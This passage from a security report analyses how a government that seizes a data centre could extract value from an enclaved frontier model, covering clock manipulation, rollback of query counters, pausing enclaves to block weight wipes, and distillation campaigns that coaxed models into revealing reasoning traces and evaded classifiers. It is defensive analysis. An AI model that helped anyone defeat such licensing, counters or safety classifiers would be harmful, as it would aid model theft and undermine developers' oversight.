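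These results do not carry over well to a seized building. TriHaRd assumes that fewer than half of the machines are hostile, and a seizure puts all of them under one host. Neighbors in another country could help, but the host would control every message to them. Triad and TriHaRd also assume an attacker who wants to keep the time service running, as a host that wants answers from the model would. The remaining safeguard would therefore be a clock that stops supplying the time when its checks fail, together with serving code that stops answering when it has no time.

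### A 30-day license and a seizure on day 3

Suppose the developer issues a 30-day license, the host seizes the building on day 3, and the developer doesn't renew the license. The license then has 27 days left on the enclave's clock. If that clock runs at a fraction *r* of its true speed from then on, the host has 27/*r* real days of use.

| Arrangement | Clock speed (*r*) | Days of use after the seizure |
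|---|---|---|
| License with an honest clock | 1 | 27 |
| License with the clock that Bettinger and colleagues slowed in Triad | 0.909 | 29.7 |
| License with a TPM running 32.5% slow | 0.675 | 40 |
| License with a counter that the hypervisor runs at half speed | 0.5 | 54 |
| License with a counter that the hypervisor has stopped | 0 | No limit |
| Gateway that stops signing on day 3 | No clock needed | 0 |

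Ordinary clock errors matter very little here. Dadhania reports in a June 2025 patch that the frequency Secure TSC provides is typically off by about 0.2 percent. Over 27 days, this adds or removes about 78 minutes, and the patch corrects for it.

Stopping the clock would extend the host's use much more than slowing it. At the failure rate in Meta's training job, about 94 percent of the seized enclaves would survive for 27 days, so with an accurate clock the license would end the host's use long before hardware faults did. With a stopped clock, only faults would limit the host's use, and the average single-server copy would last more than a year.

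A shorter license reduces the host's gain in every row except the one with the stopped clock, so a developer should secure the counter before it debates the license's length. The zero for the gateway depends on the developer responding promptly. If the developer took two days to discover the seizure, the host would have two more days of queries through whatever customer accounts it held.

### Failing open and failing closed

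Serving code also needs a rule for when it cannot complete the license check, perhaps because the clock returns an error or the gateway does not reply. Code that fails open keeps answering queries, while code that fails closed stops.

The reason to fail open is that most failures are innocent, and a hospital or ministry that depends on the model should not lose it because someone cut a cable. Innocent and hostile failures can also look alike. In SGX's former time service, the epoch changed in the same way after a battery replacement as after some attacks. But a host can cause any of these failures deliberately. If the enclave skips the license check when it cannot read the clock, the host can defeat the license by making the clock unreadable.

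Existing systems often fail closed when someone interferes with their clocks. With Secure TSC on, a Linux virtual machine shuts down if the hypervisor intercepts its reads of the counter, because it can no longer rely on the value (Dadhania, *x86/sev*, 2025). Triad shuts down its enclave when the counter and the instruction test disagree.

The serving code does not have to shut down when its clock fails briefly. At the availability that Bettinger and colleagues measured for TriHaRd, the clock would be unavailable for about nine minutes in 30 days, and the code could wait for it to return. An enclave with a protected counter can also run safely without a network connection until its license expires, because the host cannot extend that period. Running without the counter would be unsafe, because nothing would then limit how long the host could use the enclave.

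### Wiping the weights at expiry

When a license expires, the serving code can either keep the weights in memory and refuse further queries, or erase the weights. Either way, the host gets no more answers if everything works as intended. Erasing the weights also makes the expiry permanent. If they remain in memory, a host that later found a way to set the clock back could resume its queries. It could also keep the machines powered while it looked for a flaw in the enclave hardware, and then take the weights.

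A proper wipe has to erase the GPUs' memory, the main processor's memory, the key that decrypts the weights, and the enclave's temporary private key. If the temporary key remained, the host could replay a recording of the key server's original reply, and the enclave could decrypt the stored weights again.

Honest customers lose little from a wipe if the key server is available, since the enclave can restart and reload the model. If an outage cuts them off from the key server, they must wait for the connection to return, but they would need it to renew an expired license anyway. The larger risk is a clock error that wipes many enclaves at once and sends them all to the key server together. A developer could reduce this risk by having the code refuse queries first and erase the weights a few hours later.

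The host can prevent the wipe by pausing the enclave shortly before the license expires, because paused code cannot erase anything. The weights would then stay in encrypted memory for as long as the power lasted. Pausing doesn't let the host get more answers from the model. Both TDX and Secure TSC calculate time from the hardware counter, which continues while the virtual machine is paused, so the serving code would detect the expired license as soon as it resumed. But pausing preserves the weights for a physical attack, and no rule in the serving code can prevent that.

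## Query limits inside the enclave, from MLCapsule to protected counters

A license limits how long an enclave can answer queries, but the host can use the machines at full speed until the license expires. A limit on queries or tokens directly restricts how much output the host can collect for distillation.

Commercial AI services already have such limits, usually in a gateway between the customers and the model. The gateway identifies the account behind each query, adds the query's tokens to that account's total, and rejects the query if the account has reached its limit. The enclave itself does not count tokens. After a seizure, the host can bypass a gateway on the developer's premises by sending queries straight to the enclave. If the gateway is in the seized building, the host can edit its records or switch it off.

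A query counter outside the enclave still restricts the host if the serving code accepts only queries that the developer's gateway has signed. If customers need the model to work without a gateway, the enclave has to enforce the limit.

### MLCapsule's counter and detectors

*MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) moved a provider's controls into an enclave on the customer's machine, so that the customer could keep their data there while the provider kept its weights secret and could still charge for each query.

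The customer first downloads the enclave's code, which they can inspect. The enclave attests to the provider, which sends it the weights and a maximum number of queries. The enclave then seals the weights, encrypting them with a key that only the same enclave program on the same processor can derive. The customer stores the sealed file on an ordinary disk, and the enclave needs no further contact with the provider.

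For each query, the customer's software gives the enclave the sealed file and the input. If the counter is below the maximum, the enclave answers and adds one to the counter. Otherwise it returns an error. The enclave seals its state, including the counter, and hands it back to the customer for storage.

Hanzlik and colleagues also describe a version in which the provider signs a hash of every query so that customers can buy queries as they need them. This is much like the signing gateway described earlier.

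MLCapsule includes a proof that the customer learns no more about the model than they could through a paid API, as long as the hardware and encryption work. The proof does not limit how much a customer can learn from the answers. Protection against distillation therefore depends on the query counter and on detectors the researchers added to the enclave.

One of these detectors is PRADA, an existing defense against model stealing. It keeps a set of past queries and adds a new one only if it differs enough from those in the set. Ordinary queries make the set grow steadily, while the artificial queries used in known attacks mostly do not. Hanzlik and colleagues measured how much PRADA slowed the enclave, but not how many attacks it caught there. With 3,000 stored samples, PRADA took about 35 milliseconds per query for small images and 2.2 seconds for larger pictures of traffic signs.

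MLCapsule also includes a detector for attacks that use specially made images to work out a model's architecture. In a test on handwritten digits, it identified all 500 attack images and accepted all 500 ordinary ones, adding less than a millisecond per image. The researchers caution that the attack was not designed to avoid detection.

Both detectors rely on hostile queries looking unusual, so they are a weak defense for a seized language model. The host can ask realistic questions about programming or mathematics, and many would look just like a customer's. A counter is more dependable because it limits queries whatever their purpose.

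### What MLCapsule cost, and what it assumed

On a desktop computer, the enclave increased the time to classify an image from 736 to 1,145 milliseconds with the VGG-16 network (1.55 times as long) and from 197 to 427 milliseconds with the smaller MobileNet (2.16 times). Much of the extra work was decrypting the weights again for each query. A current enclave with enough memory decrypts them once, at startup. These measurements are therefore of little use for estimating the overhead of a counter, which should be negligible.

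The assumptions about the attacker matter more here. Hanzlik and colleagues exclude side-channel attacks from their proof, and advise against using the SGX processors of the time because of a newly published attack. They acknowledge that a customer could give the enclave an old sealed file, and cite other research for a remedy. They also expect some deterrence because each enclave belongs to a known customer, whom the provider can expel or take to court, but a government that has seized a data center has little reason to fear either.

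Mao and colleagues credit MLCapsule with the idea of enclosing every layer of a model, but their system, Amulet, has no query limit.

### Counting work inside an enclave

MLCapsule counts queries, which is reasonable for an image classifier because each query yields a single label. But a single query to a language model can contain 50 problems and produce many pages of output. The serving code should therefore count tokens, including those in the prompt and in any reasoning trace.

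Research on billing shows that enclaves can measure their own work reliably, in a setting where a customer pays someone else to run a program and that person may exaggerate the bill. In *S-FaaS*, Alder, Asokan and colleagues (2018) measured a program's computing time, memory and network use inside an SGX enclave, with less than 6.3 percent overhead. They built their own timing mechanism because they could not trust SGX's clocks.

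*AccTEE* (Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues, 2019) measures use without a clock, by counting the instructions a program executes and the bytes it sends and receives. Slowing the enclave down does not change these counts. The accounting added at most 10 percent to the running time.

A host that has seized an enclave wants the count to be too low, not too high, but the same method works because the enclave counts its own work. Counting tokens should also add much less overhead than counting instructions, since the serving code already handles every input and output token. None of these systems has been tried on a large language model, so this is an inference from smaller programs.

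### A rate limit depends on elapsed time

A rate limit caps queries or tokens per unit of time. A common way to enforce one is a token bucket, an allowance that refills at a steady rate up to a maximum. Before each answer, the serving code updates the allowance *A*:

*A* = min(*B*, *A* + *R* × Δ*t*)

*B* is the most the bucket can hold, *R* is the refill rate, and Δ*t* is the time since the last update. The code accepts a request for *n* tokens only if *n* is at most *A*, and then subtracts *n* from *A*.

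Suppose a server can process 5,000 tokens a second, and the developer sets *R* at 1,000 tokens a second and *B* at 1 million. If the bucket is empty, a 2,000-token exchange has to wait two seconds. But if the code gets the elapsed time from the host, the host can report that 1,000 seconds have passed and fill the bucket at once. It can repeat this whenever the bucket runs low, so only the hardware's speed limits how many tokens it can process.

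A host would slow the clock to extend a license but speed it up to defeat a rate limit, so if the serving code uses the same clock for both, each trick undermines the other. The table shows what the host would get in this example if it seized the server with a full bucket and a 30-day license.

| Speed of the enclave's clock | Tokens in 30 days with the rate limit alone | Total tokens before the license expires |
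|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 1 million | 1 million |
| Half speed | 1.3 billion | 2.6 billion, over 60 days |
| Correct | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion, over 30 days |
| 32.5% fast | 3.4 billion | 2.6 billion, over about 23 days |
| 5 times too fast | 13 billion | 2.6 billion, over 6 days |
| 10 times too fast | 13 billion | 1.3 billion, over 3 days |

If the enclave enforces both rules, the total cannot exceed *B* + *R* × *L*, where *L* is the time left on the license according to the enclave's clock. The host can change how quickly it gets the tokens but cannot exceed this limit. The limit holds only if the code rejects any clock reading earlier than the last one. Otherwise, the host could move the clock forward to fill the bucket and then back to preserve the license.

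### A query budget needs only a counter

A query budget caps the total queries or tokens an enclave will ever serve, however long it takes. If the budget is *N* tokens and the enclave has already served *u*, it accepts a request for *n* more only if

*u* + *n* ≤ *N*

and then adds *n* to *u*. Time does not appear in the rule, so changing the clock has no effect.

The code has to set *n* before it starts, although the length of a language model's response varies. It can deduct the maximum number of tokens the request allows and add back the unused ones afterwards. If it deducted the tokens only after sending the response, the host could collect the response and interrupt the enclave before it updated the count.

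The host's remaining option is to reset the enclave's count of used queries, which is possible if the enclave saves that count outside its own memory.

### Rollback and duplicate enclaves

Rollback means returning a program to an earlier saved state. Against an enclave that seals its counter to disk, as MLCapsule does, it could work as follows:

1. The enclave saves a sealed file that records 0 of 1,000 queries used. The host copies the file.
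2. The host sends 1,000 queries. The enclave saves a new file that records all of them and stops answering.
3. The host restarts the enclave and gives it the first file.
4. The enclave accepts the file, because it did write it, and the host has another 1,000 queries.

Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025), in *TEE Is Not a Healer*, point out that an enclave's protection applies only while its program is running. Once the power goes off, someone can replace the saved data with an older version without detection. Encryption does not prevent this, since the host never has to read or alter the file.

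*MammothDP* (2026) describes the same attack on a privacy budget. Its enclave publishes statistics about private data and adds noise to hide individuals. Each result still reveals a little, so the enclave deducts from a fixed budget each time. A host that supplies an older sealed file can spend the same budget again. *Nimble*, by Angel, Basu and colleagues, gives an example from the messaging service Signal, which keeps backups of users' keys in enclaves and limits wrong guesses at a user's PIN. A hostile cloud provider could make some guesses, crash the program, restore the old counter and continue guessing.

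The host can also start two enclaves from the same sealed file, each with the full 1,000 queries. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of this attack in which the host sends updates to one copy and reads from the other. Hartono, Sardar and Fetzer's system, LLD (2023), therefore combines rollback protection with a control on starting new copies. A query budget needs both, because a host that can't roll back one counter could still get more queries by creating another.

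### Hardware counters, ROTE and Nimble

The simplest remedy is a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up and keeps its value through a restart. The enclave increases the counter each time it saves its state and writes the new number into the sealed file. On restarting, it accepts the file only if that number matches the counter. Intel's SGX offered such counters in the same service as its trusted clock. Cen and Zhang suggest using them to limit how many times a customer can play a film, which is much like a query budget.

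When Matetic and colleagues tested the counters, each increase took 80 to 250 milliseconds, and the memory wore out after about 1.05 million writes. An enclave that updated its counter every 250 milliseconds would wear out the memory in about three days. Reinstalling Intel's software or removing a battery on the motherboard deleted every counter, so serving code would have to treat a missing counter as if the query limit had been reached.

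Reserving tokens in blocks would reduce the wear. If the enclave recorded each block of 100,000 tokens as spent before using any of them, 1.05 million writes would cover 105 billion tokens. A crash would waste the rest of the block, a small loss for honest customers, but would never give the host extra tokens.

ROTE stores the counter on other machines instead. When an enclave updates its state, it sends the new number to a group of enclaves elsewhere on the network. After a restart, it asks the group for the latest number and rejects any older file. The group needs

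*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

members to tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* that are unavailable. With one of each, it needs four members, and any three can confirm an update. Any two sets of three share at least two members, so at least one honest machine will know the latest number.

Nimble also uses a group of enclaves, called endorsers. Each keeps the latest entry of a ledger in memory and has no command for returning to an earlier entry. A majority of endorsers must sign each update. When a program requests the latest entry, it includes a fresh random number that the endorsers must also sign, so the host cannot replay an old reply. An endorser that crashes loses its memory and cannot rejoin under its old identity, but a majority of the old group can hand over to a new group.

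| Counter | Time per update | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SGX hardware counter | 80 to 250 milliseconds | It wears out, and a reset deletes it |
| ROTE on a local network | 1 to 2 milliseconds | Resetting every machine in the group resets the counter |
| Nimble with storage in memory | Under 3.2 milliseconds for 90% of updates | Losing most endorsers stops the service |
| Nimble with Microsoft's Azure Table storage | About 30 to 40 milliseconds at the median, and occasionally up to 2 seconds | Losing most endorsers stops the service |

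These delays are short compared with the several seconds a language model may spend on an answer. Capacity should not be a problem either, since Nimble handled about 50,000 updates a second with in-memory storage and about 2,600 with Azure. A newer system, *Rollbaccine* (2025), copies disk writes to other machines automatically, so developers do not have to rewrite their programs.

Unlike an ordinary failure, a seizure may give one host control of the entire group. According to Matetic and colleagues, an attacker can defeat ROTE only by returning every participating machine to its initial state. A host that holds all of them can do that. Nimble should do better, because its identity comes from the original endorsers' keys, and a restarted group would have a different identity. If the serving code accepts only the original identity, losing most of the endorsers would end the host's access.

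A developer could also place most of the group in another country. The enclaves would then stop whenever the connection failed, as they would with a gateway abroad. Updates would be slower too, since ROTE's delays rose to hundreds of milliseconds when its machines were far apart.

### When a counter in memory is enough

Much of this protection may be unnecessary for a seized frontier model. If a restarted enclave has to request its key from the developer, the serving code can keep the counter only in the enclave's memory. The host would then have no old counter file to restore, and a restart would erase the count but also leave the host without access to the weights.

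Whether this works depends on how an enclave regains the weights.

| How the enclave gets the weights back | What happens to a counter kept only in memory | What the budget needs |
|---|---|---|
| From the developer's key server, after the developer has closed it to the site | The host loses the weights along with the counter | Nothing more |
| From the developer's key server, before the developer notices the seizure | Each restart gives the host a new budget | A limit on key releases |
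| From a key server in the seized building | Each restart gives the host a new budget | A protected counter |
| From a key sealed on the same machine, as in MLCapsule | Each restart gives the host a new budget | A protected counter |
| From memory, because only the serving software crashed | The counter may return to zero while the weights remain | A counter stored with the key, outside the part that crashes |

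In-place recovery, in the last row, keeps customers' service running, but a host that can deliberately crash the serving software could use this recovery to reset the query count. The counter therefore has to last at least as long as the enclave's access to the weights.

Restarts before the developer notices the seizure are harder to deal with because, in a service where every crash requires a new key, the host's deliberate restarts could pass for ordinary ones. The key server could give each restarted enclave only a small query budget and deduct it from a total for the site.

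Some enclave hardware can also move a running virtual machine to another server, which involves exporting its encrypted memory. A host that could reload an old export would restore the weights along with the counter's earlier value. The developer should check that this feature is off before releasing the key.

Physical access weakens the argument further. Angel and colleagues note that modern enclaves, including Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, sacrifice some memory integrity protection for speed and cannot withstand an attacker who has the hardware. Such an attacker might be able to attach equipment to the memory and restore an old encrypted value of the counter without restarting anything. ROTE and Nimble might not help, because the same attacker could interfere with the enclaves that hold their counters. A counter in memory is therefore enough protection against a host that controls only the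 software, but it is less certain to stop a government with a hardware laboratory.

### How budgets add up across a site

The total number of tokens a site can yield depends on how many enclaves it has as well as the limit on each. If the host holds *M* enclaves and each has *N* tokens left, it can collect *M* × *N* tokens. Any enclaves it starts before the key server closes add their own budgets.

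Suppose honest customers use an average of 1,000 tokens a second on each server, and a typical exchange takes 2,000 tokens. Suppose also that the developer gives each enclave enough tokens for a given period of ordinary use, and the host seizes the enclave before any are used. The table shows how many exchanges the host could collect for different periods.

| Budget in each enclave | 1 enclave | 20 enclaves | 1,000 enclaves |
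|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (3.6 million tokens) | 1,800 | 36,000 | 1.8 million |
| 1 day (86.4 million tokens) | 43,200 | 864,000 | 43.2 million |
| 3 days (259.2 million tokens) | 129,600 | 2.6 million | 130 million |
| 30 days (2.6 billion tokens) | 1.3 million | 25.9 million | 1.3 billion |

The host would not have to wait for these periods to pass. At 5,000 tokens a second, it could use up a three-day budget in a little over 14 hours. In the earlier example of a site with 20 enclaves, starting 30 more on spare machines would raise the total from 2.6 million exchanges to about 6.5 million.

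Separate budgets also have to allow for uneven demand, since one server may be busy while its neighbor is idle. A shared counter could avoid this by letting every enclave at the site draw on one total. The enclaves would need a consistent count of the site's usage, so the counter would use a system like Nimble even if the developer supplied each enclave's own key.

### Can a limit stop distillation without stopping customers?

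The main objection to query limits is that a budget large enough for honest customers may also be large enough for distillation. A customer who relies on the model for a month needs a month's tokens, and the host could use the same tokens to generate training examples. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) identifies this conflict between usefulness and protection as a general problem for defenses against model copying. It also notes that attackers can use earlier answers to choose more informative queries, and so need fewer of them. A budget that looks safe today may therefore become too large as methods improve.

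The objection is strong against a large budget that the developer sets once, as in MLCapsule, but weaker against small budgets that the developer renews often. The enclave could report its total use to the developer, which would return a signed message setting the enclave's new ceiling at that total plus, say, another day's tokens. Because the message would set the overall ceiling instead of adding to the old one, the host would gain nothing by delivering it twice. After a seizure, the developer would stop sending renewals, and the host would have at most one day's budget per enclave.

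This resembles a short license, with the same conflict between surviving an outage and limiting a seizure. But a budget does not need a trusted clock, and it is based on how much customers normally use rather than how much the machines can produce. In the example above, a three-day license would let the host collect 648,000 exchanges by running the server at full speed, compared with 129,600 under a three-day budget. The second advantage would disappear if honest customers already kept the server fully busy.

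The developer could also give each customer a separate limit. Each customer would sign queries with a private key, and the serving code would answer only queries signed with keys on a list that the developer had signed. This would add a check on the sender, which the design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs lacks. The host could still deliver queries to the enclave, but would need a customer's key to get an answer.

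If the 20-enclave site had 200 equal customers, each would get about 13,000 exchanges from the three-day budget. A host with ten customers' keys would get about 130,000 exchanges instead of 2.6 million. The enclaves would have to share their counts of each customer's exchanges or divide the customer's allowance between them. Otherwise, the host could use a key's full allowance in each of the 20 enclaves.

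How well this works depends on where the keys are. Foreign companies that keep their keys abroad are largely out of the host government's reach. Local companies may have to hand theirs over, and customers who run their own software in the seized building may have left their keys on its machines. If the host government is also the site's largest customer, it already has a key and perhaps most of the query budget.

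A developer could combine the two replies by giving each customer a small allowance and renewing it daily. The next section examines how many exchanges real distillation campaigns have used, which would help indicate whether the remaining exchanges would be enough for useful distillation.

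## The 2026 distillation campaigns against Claude, and what a seized server could match

In 2026, Anthropic accused several Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to distill its Claude models, and for most of them it published the number of exchanges it had traced. These counts suggest roughly how much output an organization that already has a capable model considers worth collecting. They can be compared with the amount a host could collect from a seized enclave.

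### The campaigns Anthropic disclosed

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had collected over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the labs used proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

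In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 fake accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), raised the count to over 151 million exchanges between May and July. At its peak, the campaign ran nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

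| Lab | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September | What the lab was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Reasoning, grading of answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision and reasoning |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count given | Coding and tool use |
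| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, low-level (kernel) programming and long tasks |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days | Reasoning, cleaning and grading of training data, and cyber skills |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days | Coding sessions and conversations |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count given | Transcripts bought from resellers |

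Several of the labs wanted Claude's reasoning traces, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. It then saved the results as training examples for its Qwen models.

The labs also needed realistic questions, and some took them from their own customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded customers' requests to Claude and kept at least some of the responses. Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi saved its users' coding sessions and replayed them through Claude.

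A host would also need many good questions, since a server that can answer 200,000 a day is of little use to someone with only a few thousand. The seized site may supply some of them. If its customers' queries reached the enclave by the simpler of the two routes described earlier, the host can read and resend them. A large government could also draw questions from its own agencies' work.

### What the counts include

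The exchange totals overstate how many of Claude's answers went directly into a student model, because labs also used Claude for other tasks. Zhipu ran over 3 million exchanges in ten days in June, but it used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and Alibaba used it to help build its own training software. The totals also omit transcripts that labs bought from resellers and anything Anthropic failed to detect.

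The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 review by the American policy group SCSP, uses the older figures. It gives a headline total of at least 44.8 million exchanges, although its minimum figures for the four labs sum to 45.35 million. It describes all of these figures as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

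Anthropic has a stake in this because it competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls. It also has the account records, and says it traced some requests to named researchers and senior staff. The counts are probably a fair guide to the traffic Anthropic saw, but they are much weaker evidence of what the labs gained from it.

Other developers have reported much smaller cases. According to Lawfare, Google disclosed an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, which is less than one server's daily output in the estimate below.

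### The joint advisory and its dates

In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. They judged that the Chinese government was likely aware of it but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out, did not say that Beijing directed it.

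The advisory lists American models as the teachers each company used, but some of these teachers did not yet exist when their students finished training, so they could not have been used.

The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and they date R1 to early 2025. One of the 12 is Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model dates from September 2025, months after R1 and after the period the agencies give. Even the oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, a few weeks after R1. GPT-5 followed in August. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have been used to train the original R1, but the list omits o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that R1 most resembled.

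The agencies' claim about MiniMax has a similar problem. They list Gemini 3 Pro among the teachers of MiniMax's M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November.

The most likely explanation is that the agencies used model names loosely. DeepSeek released several updated versions of V3 and R1 during 2025, and MiniMax also updated M2, so each name may refer to a whole series. That would explain most of the teacher models that seem to have been released too late, but not the September model listed under a period that ended in mid-2025. The errors make the advisory poor evidence about which teacher contributed to which student, but they do not show that the campaigns never happened.

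The agencies also say Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Fable is the most capable Claude line on general sale. Anthropic mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the attempt on Fable that it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic names only the Opus line in its account of Moonshot. The agencies may have information that Anthropic lacks or chose not to publish.

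### Replies from China and independent criticism

The Next Web reported that none of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment. Alibaba had not replied to the Global Times about the June accusation when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026).

The Chinese government replied instead, with a commerce ministry spokesperson calling the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. These remarks defend distillation in general but do not address the fake accounts or the counts. Anthropic also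 accepts distillation as a legitimate method, but objects to the deception and the lack of permission.

Some critics see a double standard. Fortune (2026) discussed Anthropic's complaint alongside its $1.5 billion settlement with authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The comparison is relevant to how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but not to whether distillation works.

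Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, addresses that question in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to the February disclosure. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible for training a language model. The other two campaigns were much larger, and he estimates that at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange they yielded 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Even so, he doubts that distillation is crucial to what these labs can do. Outputs from a strong teacher model sometimes make a student model worse, and much of modern training depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks.

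Lambert wrote before the September disclosure, which put DeepSeek's count for two weeks in July at 80 times the figure he had dismissed. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that labs inside large technology companies rely less on distillation because they have data from their own businesses, and noted that Anthropic had not caught any of them. The article is now out of date on this point, because Anthropic later accused Alibaba of the largest campaign it had ever measured.

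Benchmark results cannot show how much the campaigns mattered. SCSP tracks American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from more than 50 benchmarks. The gap between the two countries' best models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP acknowledges that this pattern cannot separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineering.

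### Which defenses would survive a seizure

Anthropic's main defenses work on accounts and traffic. It bans accounts that it links to a distillation campaign and requires some users to prove their identity. It also runs programs called classifiers to flag requests that look like distillation. It shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. The agencies recommend similar measures. They also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive.

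Most of these depend on something the developer runs outside the enclave.

| Defense | Does it still work on a seized enclave? |
|---|---|
| Account bans | No. The host does not need an account. |
| Identity checks | No, unless the serving code requires a signature from an approved customer. |
| Classifiers on the developer's servers | No. The host's queries never pass through them. |
| Classifiers inside the serving code | Yes. They can refuse a query, but cannot alert the developer or ban anyone. |
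| Sharing of indicators | No. Other companies cannot see traffic inside the building. |
| Altered answers for suspected distillers | Only if the serving code itself decides whom to suspect. |
| Refusals trained into the model | Yes. The host cannot retrain the model. |
| Hidden or summarized reasoning | Yes, if the serving code does the hiding. |

A classifier inside the enclave would be weaker than the same classifier on a developer's servers. Anthropic describes a lab that sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for making Claude reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab built a larger attack from those that worked. A provider can respond by banning the accounts and updating the classifier. The classifier in a seized enclave cannot change, so a trick that works once will probably keep working. At 216,000 exchanges a day, one server could send 12,000 requests in about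 80 minutes.

Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable is more encouraging. Zhipu wanted training data on hacking, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results so much that the company switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model. A host holding only Fable would have no other model to switch to, but it could keep looking for a way around the safeguards for as long as the enclaves lasted.

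Losing account-level defenses may also matter less than the table suggests, because they have not stopped distillation so far. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts.

### How many server-days a campaign would take

The number of server-days needed to match a campaign is

server-days = exchanges × tokens per exchange ÷ (tokens per second × 86,400)

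where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Suppose a server produces 10,000 output tokens a second and an exchange takes 4,000 tokens. The server then completes 216,000 exchanges a day, the same as in the earlier examples, which halved both figures. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would take about 700 server-days, or one week on 100 servers.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Server-days | Servers needed to keep the same daily pace |
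|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, May to July | 151 million | 699 | 8 |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million a day | – | 14 |
| Moonshot, May to July | 23 million | 106 | 2 |
| MiniMax, February disclosure | 13 million | 60 | – |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 56 | 4 |
| Zhipu, 17 days | 3.4 million | 16 | 1 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | 400,000 | 2 | 1 |

On these assumptions, the site with 20 enclaves could generate more exchanges per day than Alibaba did on its busiest day, and match Alibaba's three-month total in 35 days. If the enclaves failed at the rate seen in Meta's training job, more than 90 percent would still be running after those 35 days. The 30-day license seized on day 3 would leave 27 days of use, or 540 server-days, enough for about 117 million exchanges.

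Both assumptions could be far off. Anthropic does not publish how many tokens a server running Claude produces, which depends on the model's size, the hardware, and how many queries the server handles at once. The assumed 4,000 tokens per exchange is probably too low for long coding tasks, given Lambert's range of 10,000 to 25,000. The next table shows how many server-days Alibaba's total would take under other assumptions.

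| Output tokens per second | 4,000 tokens per exchange | 10,000 tokens per exchange | 25,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,796 | 6,991 | 17,477 |
| 10,000 | 699 | 1,748 | 4,369 |
| 40,000 | 175 | 437 | 1,092 |

The time 20 servers would need varies by a factor of 100, from nine days in the best case for the host to more than two years in the worst. By then, many of the servers would have failed and the model would be badly out of date. The right-hand columns are probably too pessimistic, because some of Lambert's tokens may belong to the prompt. A server reads a prompt much faster than it writes an answer, because it can process the prompt's tokens together but has to write the answer one token at a time.

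Tasks that use tools would add more to the host's costs than to the time needed. When a model writes and tests software, it has to wait for another computer to run the code and return the result. A server that handles hundreds of tasks at once can work on some while others wait, but the host would need many of these other computers alongside the enclaves.

### Measuring a query budget against the campaigns

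The previous section left open whether a query budget sized for honest customers would still allow useful distillation. Alibaba's total is a poor test of this because it may be far more than a student model needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calculates that DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Lambert's Olmo 3 team used 20 billion tokens for the stage of training in which a model learns from written examples. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude.

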